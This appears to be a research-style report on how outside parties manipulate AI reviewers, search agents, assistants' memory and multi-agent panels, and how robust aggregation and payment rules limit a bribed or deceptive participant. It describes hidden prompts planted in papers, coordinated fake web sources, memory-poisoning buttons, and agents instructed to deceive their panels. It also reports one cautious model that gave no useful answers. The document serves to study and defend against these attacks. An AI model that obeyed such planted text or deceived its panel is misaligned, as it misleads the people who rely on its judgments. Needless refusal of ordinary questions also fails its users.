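The best-documented case of outsiders instructing AI participants comes from peer review, where several reviewers report on a paper and a conference or journal decides whether to publish it. In 2025, reporters for Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints containing text in white or tiny letters that told AI systems to review the paper favourably, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Lin (2025) identified 18 in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. The conference is the principal and the paper's author is the outside party. Often the conference did not know it had an AI participant, because human reviewers were pasting papers into chatbots against the rules.

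How well hidden instructions work depends heavily on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of 898 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without one hidden line demanding a positive review. A human reader saw an ordinary notice, but software that extracted the text found the instruction. Among papers that Gemini 3 Flash first rated below 8 out of 10, between 63 and 69 percent rose to at least 8 when the line was added, depending on the conference and year. For GPT-5.4, the figure was between 0.3 and 4.9 percent.

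These percentages cover only the papers that initially scored below the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash had rated only 13 percent of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the hidden line lifted about 8 percent of the whole sample over the threshold. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which ratings also had little room to rise. GPT-4o gave two rejected papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without hidden text, and it still listed weaknesses when hidden text told it not to. Lin also found that hidden text changed nothing when the person using the model had explicitly asked for a critical review.

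A larger panel gives only limited protection against hidden prompts. In *SafeReview* (2026), hidden prompts raised the average rating given by a range of AI reviewers from 5.72 to 7.33. The researchers then tested defences on a panel of four AI reviewers whose scores were combined, reasoning that an attack would have to work on several reviewers at once. But all four read the same paper, so an author has to plant the text only once to reach the whole panel.

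### How conferences responded

In July 2025, ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, compared hiding prompts in papers to bribery. Its *Publication Ethics* states that hidden prompts are misconduct even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI, just as offering a reviewer a bribe is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. The organisers found a handful of hidden prompts in papers they had already accepted. They left the acceptances in place because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board.

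The rules have since become stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every submission by any author of an offending paper, even if some of the paper's authors did not know about the prompt. Li and colleagues note that ICLR classified hidden instructions as research misconduct for 2026. One author quoted by the Blog of the APA (2025) did not know that a conference was screening for hidden prompts until it rejected the author's paper for containing one. The author had not told the co-authors about the prompt.

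ICML also began using hidden instructions itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers marked each paper with an invisible request to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They detected AI use in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use it, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden request more than 80 percent of the time. This rate does not contradict the resistance that Li and colleagues found in GPT-5.4, because a model may treat a harmless request for a phrase differently from a demand for a favourable verdict. The tests still show that text invisible to human readers was changing what leading models wrote in 2026.

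NeurIPS planted similar prompts in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the prompt (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). He reversed the rejection when he found hidden prompts in a second paper.

AI reviewers are becoming official. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot for the 2026 meeting of the AI conference AAAI, in which a leading model, working in several stages with coding and web search tools, produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. When a conference uses official AI reviews, an author's hidden prompt can reach a model without any reviewer breaking the rules.

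### False evidence on the web

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly compared instruction with deception in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They tested search agents, which are models that search the web and write a recommendation. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each one chose a product or service that an attacker might want to promote. They replaced one or three of the ten search results with fabricated ones and checked whether the agent recommended the promoted product or service. Each of 13 models was given every question once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of planted material, for a total of 308 cases per model.

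| Planted material | Average success over 13 models | Highest success for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search summary that the page itself does not support | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

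Agents almost never obeyed hidden instructions, but many of them believed false evidence. The first two rows give the clearest comparison because the researchers hid both kinds of text in the same places. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 1 case out of 44 when the text was a command and in 8 when it was a claim stated as fact.

Agreement between sources mattered more than repetition. When the planted sources seemed independent, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product 39 percent of the time with one source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Extra copies of a single source and position in the list made no difference. The construction firm would do better to set up three modest, seemingly unrelated websites than to publish the same invented flood history three times.

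Averaged over all six kinds of material, the manipulation's success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude often said that the planted results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. The same caution made it less useful in a second test about add-ons for AI agents. With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answers in the ten scenarios, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly all manipulation in the main test, gave useful answers in all ten. But when the researchers planted three sources praising an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing the add-on every time.

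Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages were already in the top ten results, but getting them there takes work and may fail. They tested product recommendations, so the effect of a false record of past floods on a probability estimate could be larger or smaller. When the most successful method failed to win an endorsement, it still shifted the answer noticeably towards the attacker's product 15 percent of the time.

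### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants now store facts and preferences between conversations. An outsider who writes to that store even once can influence later answers. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to do this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts in which 31 companies, from 14 industries, told an assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them first.

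The companies put these prompts behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company. The assistant is deceived about who is giving the instruction, because it stores the company's instruction as though it were the user's. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that anyone can add to a website.

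Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of an executive who commits millions to a cloud provider on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies will try to manipulate AI advice when it is easy, but only weak evidence of how often they succeed.

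The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan metaphorically calls such methods "digital bribery", although the company pays neither the assistant nor its owner. In the flood example, a city analyst might click such a button on an engineering firm's website in March, then in June ask the same assistant to weigh the five forecasts.

### Talking a model round

An outsider who can talk to the model directly may be able to persuade it. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages in which customers sought refunds, rebookings and other concessions that company policy did not allow. Five models played customer service agents in ten kinds of business. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far the model went along with the customer, and Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success.

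Customers succeeded about 56 percent of the time with airlines, 28 percent with hotels and no more than 6 percent with healthcare portals and second-hand marketplaces. After adjusting for the business and the judge, their success rate ranged from 26.5 percent against DeepSeek v3.2 to 6.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.1. The most effective technique, breaking a forbidden request into parts that looked innocent, worked 26 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for asking the model to play a role. Some messages were closer to commands than to arguments, so the benchmark measures a mixture of the two.

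These figures measure what the models said they would do. Zhang scored only the first reply, and the models had no tools to issue a refund. The airline result may also partly reflect the particular messages used, since there were only ten per business on average.

Losses from manipulation are easier to measure in negotiations. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers bargain over coffee beans that were worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. When GPT-5 played both sides 1,000 times without special tactics, every deal benefited both. The researchers then gave the buyer tactics from a pool of about 30,000, which a model had generated from Wikipedia articles. Many were absurd, such as citing an invented treaty that capped the price of beans. Against these tactics, GPT-5 as the seller sold at a loss in 0.5 percent of negotiations,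 Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 percent and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent.

A rate of 0.5 percent means one success in 200 attempts on average. That is no use to a firm that gets only one conversation with a forecaster, but it could help a firm that can start as many as it likes.

Persuasion does not require a false statement. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues kept a paper's evidence fixed and repeatedly rewrote its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The rewriting succeeded 75.1 percent of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. The AI reviewer sometimes dropped criticisms of weaknesses that had not changed. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing in such a paper. Reviewers ought to reward clearer writing, so it is hard to say where improvement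 ends and manipulation begins. Wang and colleagues found little evidence so far that manipulation of any kind has changed a conference's decisions.

### The substitution argument

An outside party that cares only about profit will use whichever method leaves it with the most money. If the city makes its forecasters harder to bribe, the firm may manipulate them instead. Resistance to bribes then protects the city only to the extent that manipulation is expensive or unreliable.

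If a method costs c whether or not it works, succeeds with probability p and brings the firm G when it succeeds, the firm's expected profit is pG − c. Suppose an inflated forecast is worth $1 million to the firm. A $200,000 bribe that works 90 percent of the time has an expected profit of $700,000. Planting false web pages for $5,000, with a 30 percent chance of success, has an expected profit of $295,000, so the firm prefers to bribe.

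If the city makes bribery impossible, the firm turns to the web pages, and the chance of a distorted forecast falls from 90 percent to 30 percent. But if the web pages worked 80 percent of the time, their expected profit would be $795,000 and the firm would have chosen them from the start, so preventing bribery would not have reduced the risk.

The firm can also combine the two methods if it sees the forecast before the city acts on it, planting the pages first and paying the bribe only if they fail. At the original 30 percent chance of success, this raises its expected profit to $785,000, more than the bribe alone. A rational briber would therefore often try manipulation first, even where bribery works better.

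These sums are invented, but several findings suggest that manipulation takes little money or effort. The tools that Microsoft found are free. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker needs only a few coordinated pages, while the defender has to check the sources behind every answer. Failed attempts are also easy to repeat. Al Bayan reports that in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hidden instructions hijacked AI agents in 57 percent of single attempts, and in 80 percent of cases when the attacker could try 25 times.

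Manipulation also scales better than bribery across a panel. If all five forecasters consult the same flood records, the firm has to falsify them only once. If that raises each forecast by ten points, the average rises from 20 to 30 percent. Bribing one forecaster to exaggerate by fifty points raises the average just as much, but it puts that forecast far above the others.

The weaker premise is that manipulation works. The 31.4 percent that Chen and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Flash is an average across methods, and a competent attacker would use one of the better ones. The best method succeeded 23 to 75 percent of the time for 11 of their 13 models, but 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The substitution argument is therefore strong for a panel of the more vulnerable models and weak for one made up of the most resistant, at least until someone finds a method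 that works on them.

### What only a bribe can buy

The argument also assumes that manipulation can achieve whatever a bribe would. This is plausible for a single inflated forecast. But the city might instead ask for a new forecast every month for two years, compare the five reports and occasionally audit one. An operator who has taken the firm's money can look at the forecaster's past reports, keep the exaggeration to eight points, and report honestly in any month when an audit seems likely. A planted web page can't adjust like this, and the firm has little control over how it affects the model's forecasts.

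There is some evidence that manipulated answers look less credible. Chen and colleagues had a separate model rate the credibility of each answer from 0 to 1 without knowing whether an attack had occurred. Answers that endorsed the planted product averaged 0.39, against 0.79 for answers from failed attacks. Part of the gap may be because an unfamiliar brand looks odd in any answer. For the consumer technology questions, the researchers also had each agent's own model rate its answers. Answers from successful attacks scored 0.61 on these self-ratings but 0.30 from the separate model. A city that relied on each forecaster to check its own answers would miss much of the drop in credibility.

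An outsider can learn some of what an insider knows by rehearsing the manipulation. If the forecaster runs on a publicly available model, the firm can test its false records on a copy until the forecast looks natural, much as Yang and colleagues revised papers against an AI reviewer. Rehearsal is less useful when the firm does not know the forecaster's instructions, its other data or the city's rules for auditing. A bribed operator knows the instructions and the other data, and may also know the auditing rules.

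Bribery also lasts longer than manipulation in some settings. Microsoft's experience with Copilot suggests that a manipulation can stop working when the developer updates its protections, whereas a bribed operator can adjust the forecast again after each update. If the forecaster reads only sealed river gauges that the city controls, the firm cannot influence it through a falsified page or a conversation, but it can still pay the person who runs the system.

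These advantages come from bribing a person. Nobody has shown that an AI system would accept a payment and then keep its distortion small enough to go unnoticed for months. A city that uses manipulation-resistant models and controls their inputs has the most reason to worry about bribes to the models' operators, because it has already blocked the cheaper methods.

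## How far one dishonest participant can move a group decision

Once the construction firm controls one forecaster's report, the effect on the city's spending depends on how the aggregator combines all five. Suppose that this time the honest forecasts are close together, at 30, 32, 35, 36 and 40 percent. Their mean is 34.6 percent, and their median, the middle report, is 35 percent. If the firm gets the highest forecaster to report 95 percent instead of 40, the mean rises to 45.6 percent, and at $1 million per percentage point the city spends an extra $11 million. The median stays at 35 percent because that forecaster was already above the middle.

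### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The firm would do better to bribe the lowest forecaster, because that report then moves from below the median to above it. The table shows what happens if the firm bribes the lowest forecasters first and has each report 95 percent. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three.

| Forecasters bought | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
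|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 34.3% | 35% |
| One | 47.6% | 37.0% | 36% |
| Two | 60.2% | 57.0% | 40% |
| Three | 72.2% | 76.7% | 95% |

If the firm bribes one of the five participants, the median moves by a single point. If it bribes two, the median still cannot exceed the highest honest report. If it bribes three, it can set the median wherever it likes, and the city would have been better off using the mean.

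The median is also easier to move when honest forecasters disagree. In the earlier panel, with forecasts of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, bribing the lowest forecaster raises the median from 20 to 25 percent and spending by $5 million. Using the median would also lead the city to ignore an honest forecaster who reported 95 percent after noticing a crack in an upstream dam, just as it ignores a bribed one.

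### Votes and thresholds

Many decisions are all or nothing. Suppose the city builds a barrier only if the combined forecast reaches 36 percent, and the honest panel falls short whether the city uses the mean or the median. One forecaster would have to add seven points to its report to raise the mean to 36 percent, while the middle forecaster could raise the median to 36 percent by reporting 36 instead of 35. The median resists large lies better than the mean does, but in this case a smaller lie is enough to change the decision if the city uses the median.

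A majority vote has the same weakness. If each forecaster votes for the barrier when its own estimate is at least 36 percent, the barrier loses three votes to two, and the same one-point change reverses the result. With an odd number of forecasters, this vote always gives the same result as comparing the median with the threshold.

If the threshold were 50 percent, no single forecaster could change the decision. Even if the forecaster with the lowest estimate reported 100 percent, the mean would rise to only 48.6 percent and the median to 36 percent. The value of a bribe, which affects its price, therefore depends heavily on how close the honest result is to the threshold.

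### The best rule when some experts lie

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, start from an example in which five judges score an athlete and some may have taken bribes to raise or lower the score. They ask which rule for combining experts' reports does best if up to k of the n experts are dishonest and the decision-maker does not know which ones. Each expert reports only "high" or "low". The dishonest experts know the truth, see the honest reports and can coordinate.

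Guo and Kong judge each rule by its worst-case regret, the most by which its expected error can exceed that of an ideal aggregator that sees only the honest reports and knows how the experts' information is related. If error is the absolute difference between the rule's output and the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. The proof requires the share of dishonest experts to be below a limit that depends on how informative the experts are.

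With five experts and one possible liar, a split of four "high" to one "low" gives a trimmed mean of 100 percent, so a lone dissenter has no effect. A split of three to two gives 67 percent. If one expert then switches from "high" to "low", the trimmed mean falls from 67 to 33 percent, while the plain average falls only from 60 to 40. Trimming therefore reduces a lone liar's influence when the rest of the panel agrees, but increases it when the panel is closely divided.

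The regret depends on the share of dishonest experts, not their number. One liar among five does as much damage as twenty among a hundred, so a larger panel helps the city only if the firm cannot afford to buy the same fraction of it. Guo and Kong also prove that in more general settings, where experts can give more detailed reports, a small group of liars can do serious harm.

### RoPoLL and panels of AI judges

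Developers often use panels of AI models to grade the output of other models. Each judge scores an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and the usual method, called PoLL, averages the scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, a paper at an ICML workshop, analyse what happens when some of the judges fail. They calculate the expected error of the average as

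(1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

where N is the number of judges, αᵢ is how often judge i fails, μᵢ is the average score it gives when it fails, and y is the true score. If one of five judges always reports 1,003 when the true score is 3, the average is wrong by 200. Adding five good judges halves the error, but the bad judge can restore it by reporting 2,003. The error therefore has no upper bound, however many judges are on the panel.

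This result holds only when scores are unbounded. If a city accepts only forecasts between 0 and 100 percent, one of five forecasters can move the mean by at most 20 points, which is still $20 million.

RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Every score pulls equally hard on the geometric median, whereas more distant scores pull harder on an average. The program starts from the ordinary average, gives each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from the current result, recalculates the weighted average, and repeats this until the result stops changing. For a single number, such as a flood forecast, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

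RoPoLL differs from taking a separate median for each attribute when a judge's false scores look normal individually but odd together. Suppose the true scores on two attributes are both 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a corrupted judge reports 0 and 5. Both scores are allowed, but together they lie about 3.5 units from the truth, so RoPoLL gives them less weight.

Acharya and colleagues scored three sets of answers with 13 open-weight models, formed panels of three judges, and replaced between 0 and 50 percent of the scores with bad ones. When 30 percent of the scores had every attribute pushed at random to the top or bottom of the scale, one panel's typical error was 1.18 when combining scores with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with averaging. When no scores were replaced, RoPoLL increased the error by at most 6.4 percent. The largest gap was an error of about 4,951 for averaging against 9.2 for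 RoPoLL, but the scale ran from 0 to 4, so rejecting scores outside that range would have removed most of the gap. The two methods did about equally well when the bad scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the scores are corrupt. On a panel of three, the method can withstand one bad judge but not two.
- The good judges are right on average. If the firm has planted the same false flood records in front of all five forecasters, the median will be wrong too.
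- The judges' errors are independent, given the true score. A version of the proof allows correlated errors but gives a weaker guarantee.

The independence assumption matters in practice because the judges' scores in these tests had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent judges would, and a panel of any size reduces it no more than two independent judges would.

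The tests also spread bad scores at random across judges and answers. A bribed judge would distort scores the same way whenever the firm's interests were at stake, and would choose how much to distort them. The theory allows for such a judge, but the experiments give little evidence of how well RoPoLL would do against one.

### When participants read each other's reports

These rules all treat reports as separate numbers. In many AI systems, participants read one another's answers and revise their own, or another language model reads all the answers and writes the final one. A bribed participant can then persuade as well as vote, by inventing evidence or attacking the honest answers. It may win over enough of the others that a median or a majority vote no longer helps.

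Agreement among models after a discussion is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement before it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared models that debated with models that reconsidered their answers alone. Debate had a small estimated gain in accuracy over a vote on the initial answers. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after private reflection, even though no member was dishonest.

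Several teams have measured how much one or more deceptive members can worsen this problem. The teams instructed or trained these members to deceive rather than paying them, so the experiments show how much damage a bribe could do once a participant or its operator had accepted it, but not whether anyone would accept it.

### An aggregator that cannot check the source

The most alarming result comes from an early paper, *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, March 2025), which tested a "mixture of agents". In this setup, three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, writes the reply. In one test, the system had to answer hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The honest models knew the right answer and argued for it, while the aggregator saw their arguments but not the passage.

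In the worst case, the aggregator was Mixtral 8x22B and each model had only part of the passage. Mixtral answered 37.9 percent of questions correctly alone and 92.8 percent with six honest advisers. When one of the six argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3 percent. Removing that adviser, along with its part of the passage, raised accuracy by 45 points, so a dishonest adviser did far more harm than a missing one.

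One such deceiver did much less damage in other conditions. When every adviser had the whole passage and the aggregator was Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced accuracy from 97.4 to 87.8 percent. A milder deceiver, which argued for the wrong answer without attacking the right one, reduced accuracy to 96.4 percent. With one strong deceiver, accuracy fell from 99.0 to 91.8 percent for the larger Llama-3.1-405B and from 98.2 to 71.8 percent for the small 8B version. When four of the six advisers were deceptive, the 70B aggregator was right 29.4 percent of the time.

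Wolf and colleagues also tested the system on 805 open-ended questions, using a judge to compare its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. After adjustment for length, the honest mixture won 49.2 percent of comparisons. With one deceiver it won 37.9 percent, about the same as the aggregator model working alone. A larger aggregator did not make the system more resistant on these questions, and a larger deceiver did more harm.

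One defence adapted robust aggregation to text by sorting the three answers that reached the aggregator into two groups by similarity and dropping the smaller group. In the worst case on the reading test, this raised accuracy from 44 to 82 percent. Like a median, it relies on the honest answers outnumbering the false ones and resembling each other.

### Debates between different model families

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, June 2026) tested three-member panels that debated for five rounds. Two members were always honest copies of the same model. The third was another copy of that model, an honest model from a different family, or that second model instructed to defend a wrong answer confidently. The table gives the honest members' accuracy after the last round.

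| Honest members and task | Third member is another copy | Third member is different and honest | Third member is different and deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

A deceptive partner halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 still missed out on the gain of about seven points in accuracy that an honest partner from another model family would have given it. If a city adds a forecaster from a new developer to get a different view, and the firm then bribes that forecaster, the city loses this benefit on top of any direct harm.

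The deceptive partner influenced Llama by making it change its answer far more often. In the first round of revision, Llama changed its answer at 12 percent of opportunities in panels of identical honest models and at 44 percent with a deceptive partner. In both cases, nearly all of the changes ended in a wrong answer.

The quality of the deceiver's argument made little difference. The researchers tested four versions of the attack on GPT-4.1 panels, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, with 100 problems for each. The share of initially correct panels in which at least one honest member ended up wrong ranged from 5.4 to 10.0 percent, with no consistent trend. But these were mathematics problems, where an honest model can check a derivation for itself. A clever argument about flood risk might be harder to dismiss.

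An honest member from another model family can also protect a panel that already has a deceiver. In panels of two honest Llama models and one deceptive copy, at least one honest member abandoned a correct answer in 30.8 percent of the cases where both started out right. When an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the honest Llama models, this fell to 6.1 percent. Part of the drop is because gpt-oss-120b is better at math and its own answers count in the second figure. Still, the result suggests that a city gets more protection from forecasters with different strengths than from copies of one model.

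### MADBench

The most recent of the three main studies found the honest members much harder to persuade. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran panels of five agents that answered a question, read one another's answers and evidence, and revised once. A sixth model, the orchestrator, then wrote the final answer. All six models were GPT-4o unless stated otherwise. The researchers instructed some of the five agents to promote wrong answers and counted how often the final answer went from right to wrong.

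| Dishonest agents out of five | All promote the same wrong answer | Each chooses its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Two | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Three | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Dishonest agents were more effective when they agreed on one lie than when they told several competing ones, as they would be in a vote. In all of these set-ups, at most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the damage happened when the orchestrator weighed the reports rather than when the honest agents read them. Two or three rounds of debate gave roughly the same results as one.

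In one published case, a dishonest majority won without persuading anyone to adopt its answer. The question was which film ranked first at the worldwide box office, and the reference answer was Avatar. Three agents promoted Avengers: Endgame. The two honest agents first answered Avatar, searched again after reading the other reports, and then called the evidence inconclusive. The orchestrator now had three confident reports for Endgame and two uncertain ones, and it chose Endgame. The low rate of switching therefore understates the influence a bribed participant can have.

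The percentages are based on small numbers. They include only questions that the panel answered correctly when there was no attack, so 28.3 percent is 15 of 53 questions. The first row of the table is another reason for caution. A single dishonest agent has nobody to coordinate with, so its two figures should be close, but one is twice the other. This may be due to differences between the instructions or to chance.

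Newer models did better. When three agents promoted the same wrong answer, the final answer changed in 6.9 percent of cases when every model was GPT-5 and in 3.3 percent when every model was GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure may be little more than ordinary variation, since the answer also went from right to wrong in 1.9 to 3.8 percent of cases when the researchers gave three GPT-4o agents goals unrelated to the answer, such as wasting computing time.

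### Why the findings differ

The number of dishonest members does not explain why the effects differed in size between the studies. Wolf and colleagues' system lost just over half of its correct answers in the worst case with one deceiver among six advisers, while three deceivers among five members changed little more than a quarter of the answers in MADBench.

A better explanation is what the honest models could check, since a model that can solve the problem has less reason to trust another agent's confident claim. Mixtral had to judge between arguments about a passage it could not read. The honest agents in MADBench could search documents, and the orchestrator received each agent's evidence along with its answer. Nilayam and colleagues' panels could all redo the mathematics, but Llama-3.1-70B began with only 44 percent of its answers correct, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4.1.

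The models also differ in age and ability. In MADBench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Astra under the same protocol cut the attack's success by almost 90%. Results from 2025 with Llama and Mixtral models are therefore a poor guide to a panel of leading models at the end of 2026, though they may still apply to a panel of cheap models.

The studies also measure different outcomes. The 3.26 percent in MADBench is a share of honest agents, while the 28.3 percent is a share of final answers. Wolf and colleagues report the accuracy of the final answer on all questions, and Nilayam and colleagues report the accuracy of the honest members without combining their answers into a decision. Comparing the 3.26 percent with the fall from 92.8 to 44.3 percent would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the systems.

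The deceivers in these three studies only followed written instructions. One trained to persuade can do much more harm, even to recent models. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that one such agent cut the accuracy of a panel with three honest members from 69 to 25 percent, although retraining the honest members largely removed the effect. Bribing an ordinary forecaster would not give the construction firm this skill, but an operator it paid could replace the forecaster with a trained persuader.

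The main uncertainty in applying these results to the flood panel is that the panel answers a different type of question. The experiments used problems with definite answers, which an honest model can often verify. Nobody can verify in the same way whether the chance of a flood is 35 or 45 percent. Honest forecasters are therefore probably easier to sway than the MADBench figures suggest, but the experiments do not test this.

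### Who controls the aggregator

A language model can combine agents' answers better than a vote because it can weigh evidence. When three of five agents agree on a lie, a majority vote always gives the wrong answer. GPT-4o, as the orchestrator combining the answers, kept the right one in almost 72 percent of such cases. In a related test, three of five agents had false documents planted in their databases and named John Clarke as the American experimental physicist who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, while the other two correctly named John Clauser. The orchestrator chose the minority answer because the three agents' reports lacked reliable sources.

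But the orchestrator is an especially valuable target for an attacker in this arrangement. When Liu and colleagues put malicious instructions into it, they changed the final answer in 100 percent of cases, whatever the five agents reported. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) also describe a central orchestrator as a single point of failure, though in systems where agents divide up a task instead of voting on it.

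A firm that can bribe whoever runs the aggregator does not need to bribe any of the forecasters. This is true even if the aggregator is a simple formula, since someone has to run the program, but a formula is much easier to check. If the city publishes the five reports, anyone can recalculate their median in a few seconds. A language model's written judgment is harder to audit, because running the model again may produce a different answer even if no one tampered with the first.

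## What a bribe has to cost

A good aggregator limits how far one bought report can move the decision. The city can also make reports expensive to buy. If it pays forecasters for accuracy, a forecaster loses money by lying, and a briber has to cover that loss. Wüthrich and colleagues calculate how much the city must offer for accuracy to make bribery unprofitable, and they identify cases where no amount is enough.

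### The model

In their model, the city announces a decision rule and a payment rule before anyone reports. The decision rule, F, turns the reports into an amount of spending. The payment rule gives each forecaster a sum that depends on the reports and on whether the flood came. It has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, and the payments cannot be negative or add up to more than a budget, β. The paper compares the resulting spending with f(Q), the amount the city would choose if it knew the honest beliefs, Q. (F does not have to equal f, because a slightly different rule might attract fewer lies.)

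Each forecaster also gains C for every dollar the city spends. For a landowner who would lose from a barrier, C is negative. The city doesn't know the forecasters' beliefs or stakes. γ is an upper limit on the combined size of the stakes.

In the bribery version, the forecasters have no stakes of their own. A briber who gains v for each dollar the city spends offers some of them a share C of each dollar, and they see the offers before they report. The briber's profit on each dollar spent is v minus the total share it has promised.

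### Sensitivity

The value of a lie depends on how strongly the decision responds to reports. For a smooth rule, the slope would measure this, but many rules jump. A city might build a bridge only if the chance of staying under budget is at least 80 percent. Wüthrich and colleagues therefore define sensitivity by means of a random walk. Start from some set of reports, pick k forecasters, and change their reports one at a time in random order, each by at most δ. Then add up the sizes of the resulting changes in the decision. Λ(k, δ) is the largest expected total that any such walk can produce, and the sensitivity of the decision is

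Δ = the maximum, over k and δ, of Λ(k, δ)² / (δ · k · log(3k))

When spending is ℓ times the average of n reports, each step changes it by at most ℓδ/n, so k steps change it by at most kδℓ/n. The maximum comes from moving all n reports across the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives a sensitivity of Δ = ℓ²/(n log 3n). Doubling the slope ℓ quadruples the sensitivity, because each point of exaggeration moves twice as much money, which makes it worthwhile for a forecaster to exaggerate twice as far. Sensitivity is zero only if the decision ignores the reports.

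### Why a private stake always distorts

Theorem 1 concerns forecasters with stakes of their own. Whatever mechanism the city chooses, there are some beliefs, and some stakes within the limit γ, for which spending misses the target in every equilibrium. For small stakes the error is at least about

(1/16) · (γ/β) · Δ

A larger budget shrinks this error but never removes it. The proof allows for payment rules that depend on the other forecasters' reports and for decision rules with jumps, so these designs cannot remove the error either.

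This happens because a participant loses almost nothing by lying slightly under a scoring rule, but gains as much from the first point of exaggeration as from the tenth.

Decisions with a threshold do even worse. If the city builds a $10 million barrier only above a certain forecast, a forecaster just below that threshold can trigger the whole expense with a tiny lie. In general, if the target decision jumps by an amount d, the error can be at least d/16 for any stake above zero and any budget. For the barrier, that is $625,000.

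The theorem depends on the stakes being secret. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) showed that a principal who knows an expert's stake in a decision can cancel it by subtracting the expert's gain from the expert's score. If an insurer earns one cent per dollar of flood spending, the city takes one cent per dollar off the insurer's fee. If the city knows the insurer's gain from each decision only to within a range of width δ, the insurer can earn at most 2δ by lying. This could work for an insurer whose interests are on public record, but it is much less useful against a bribe, because the parties have strong reason to hide the bribe and the briber can raise it once the city starts making deductions.

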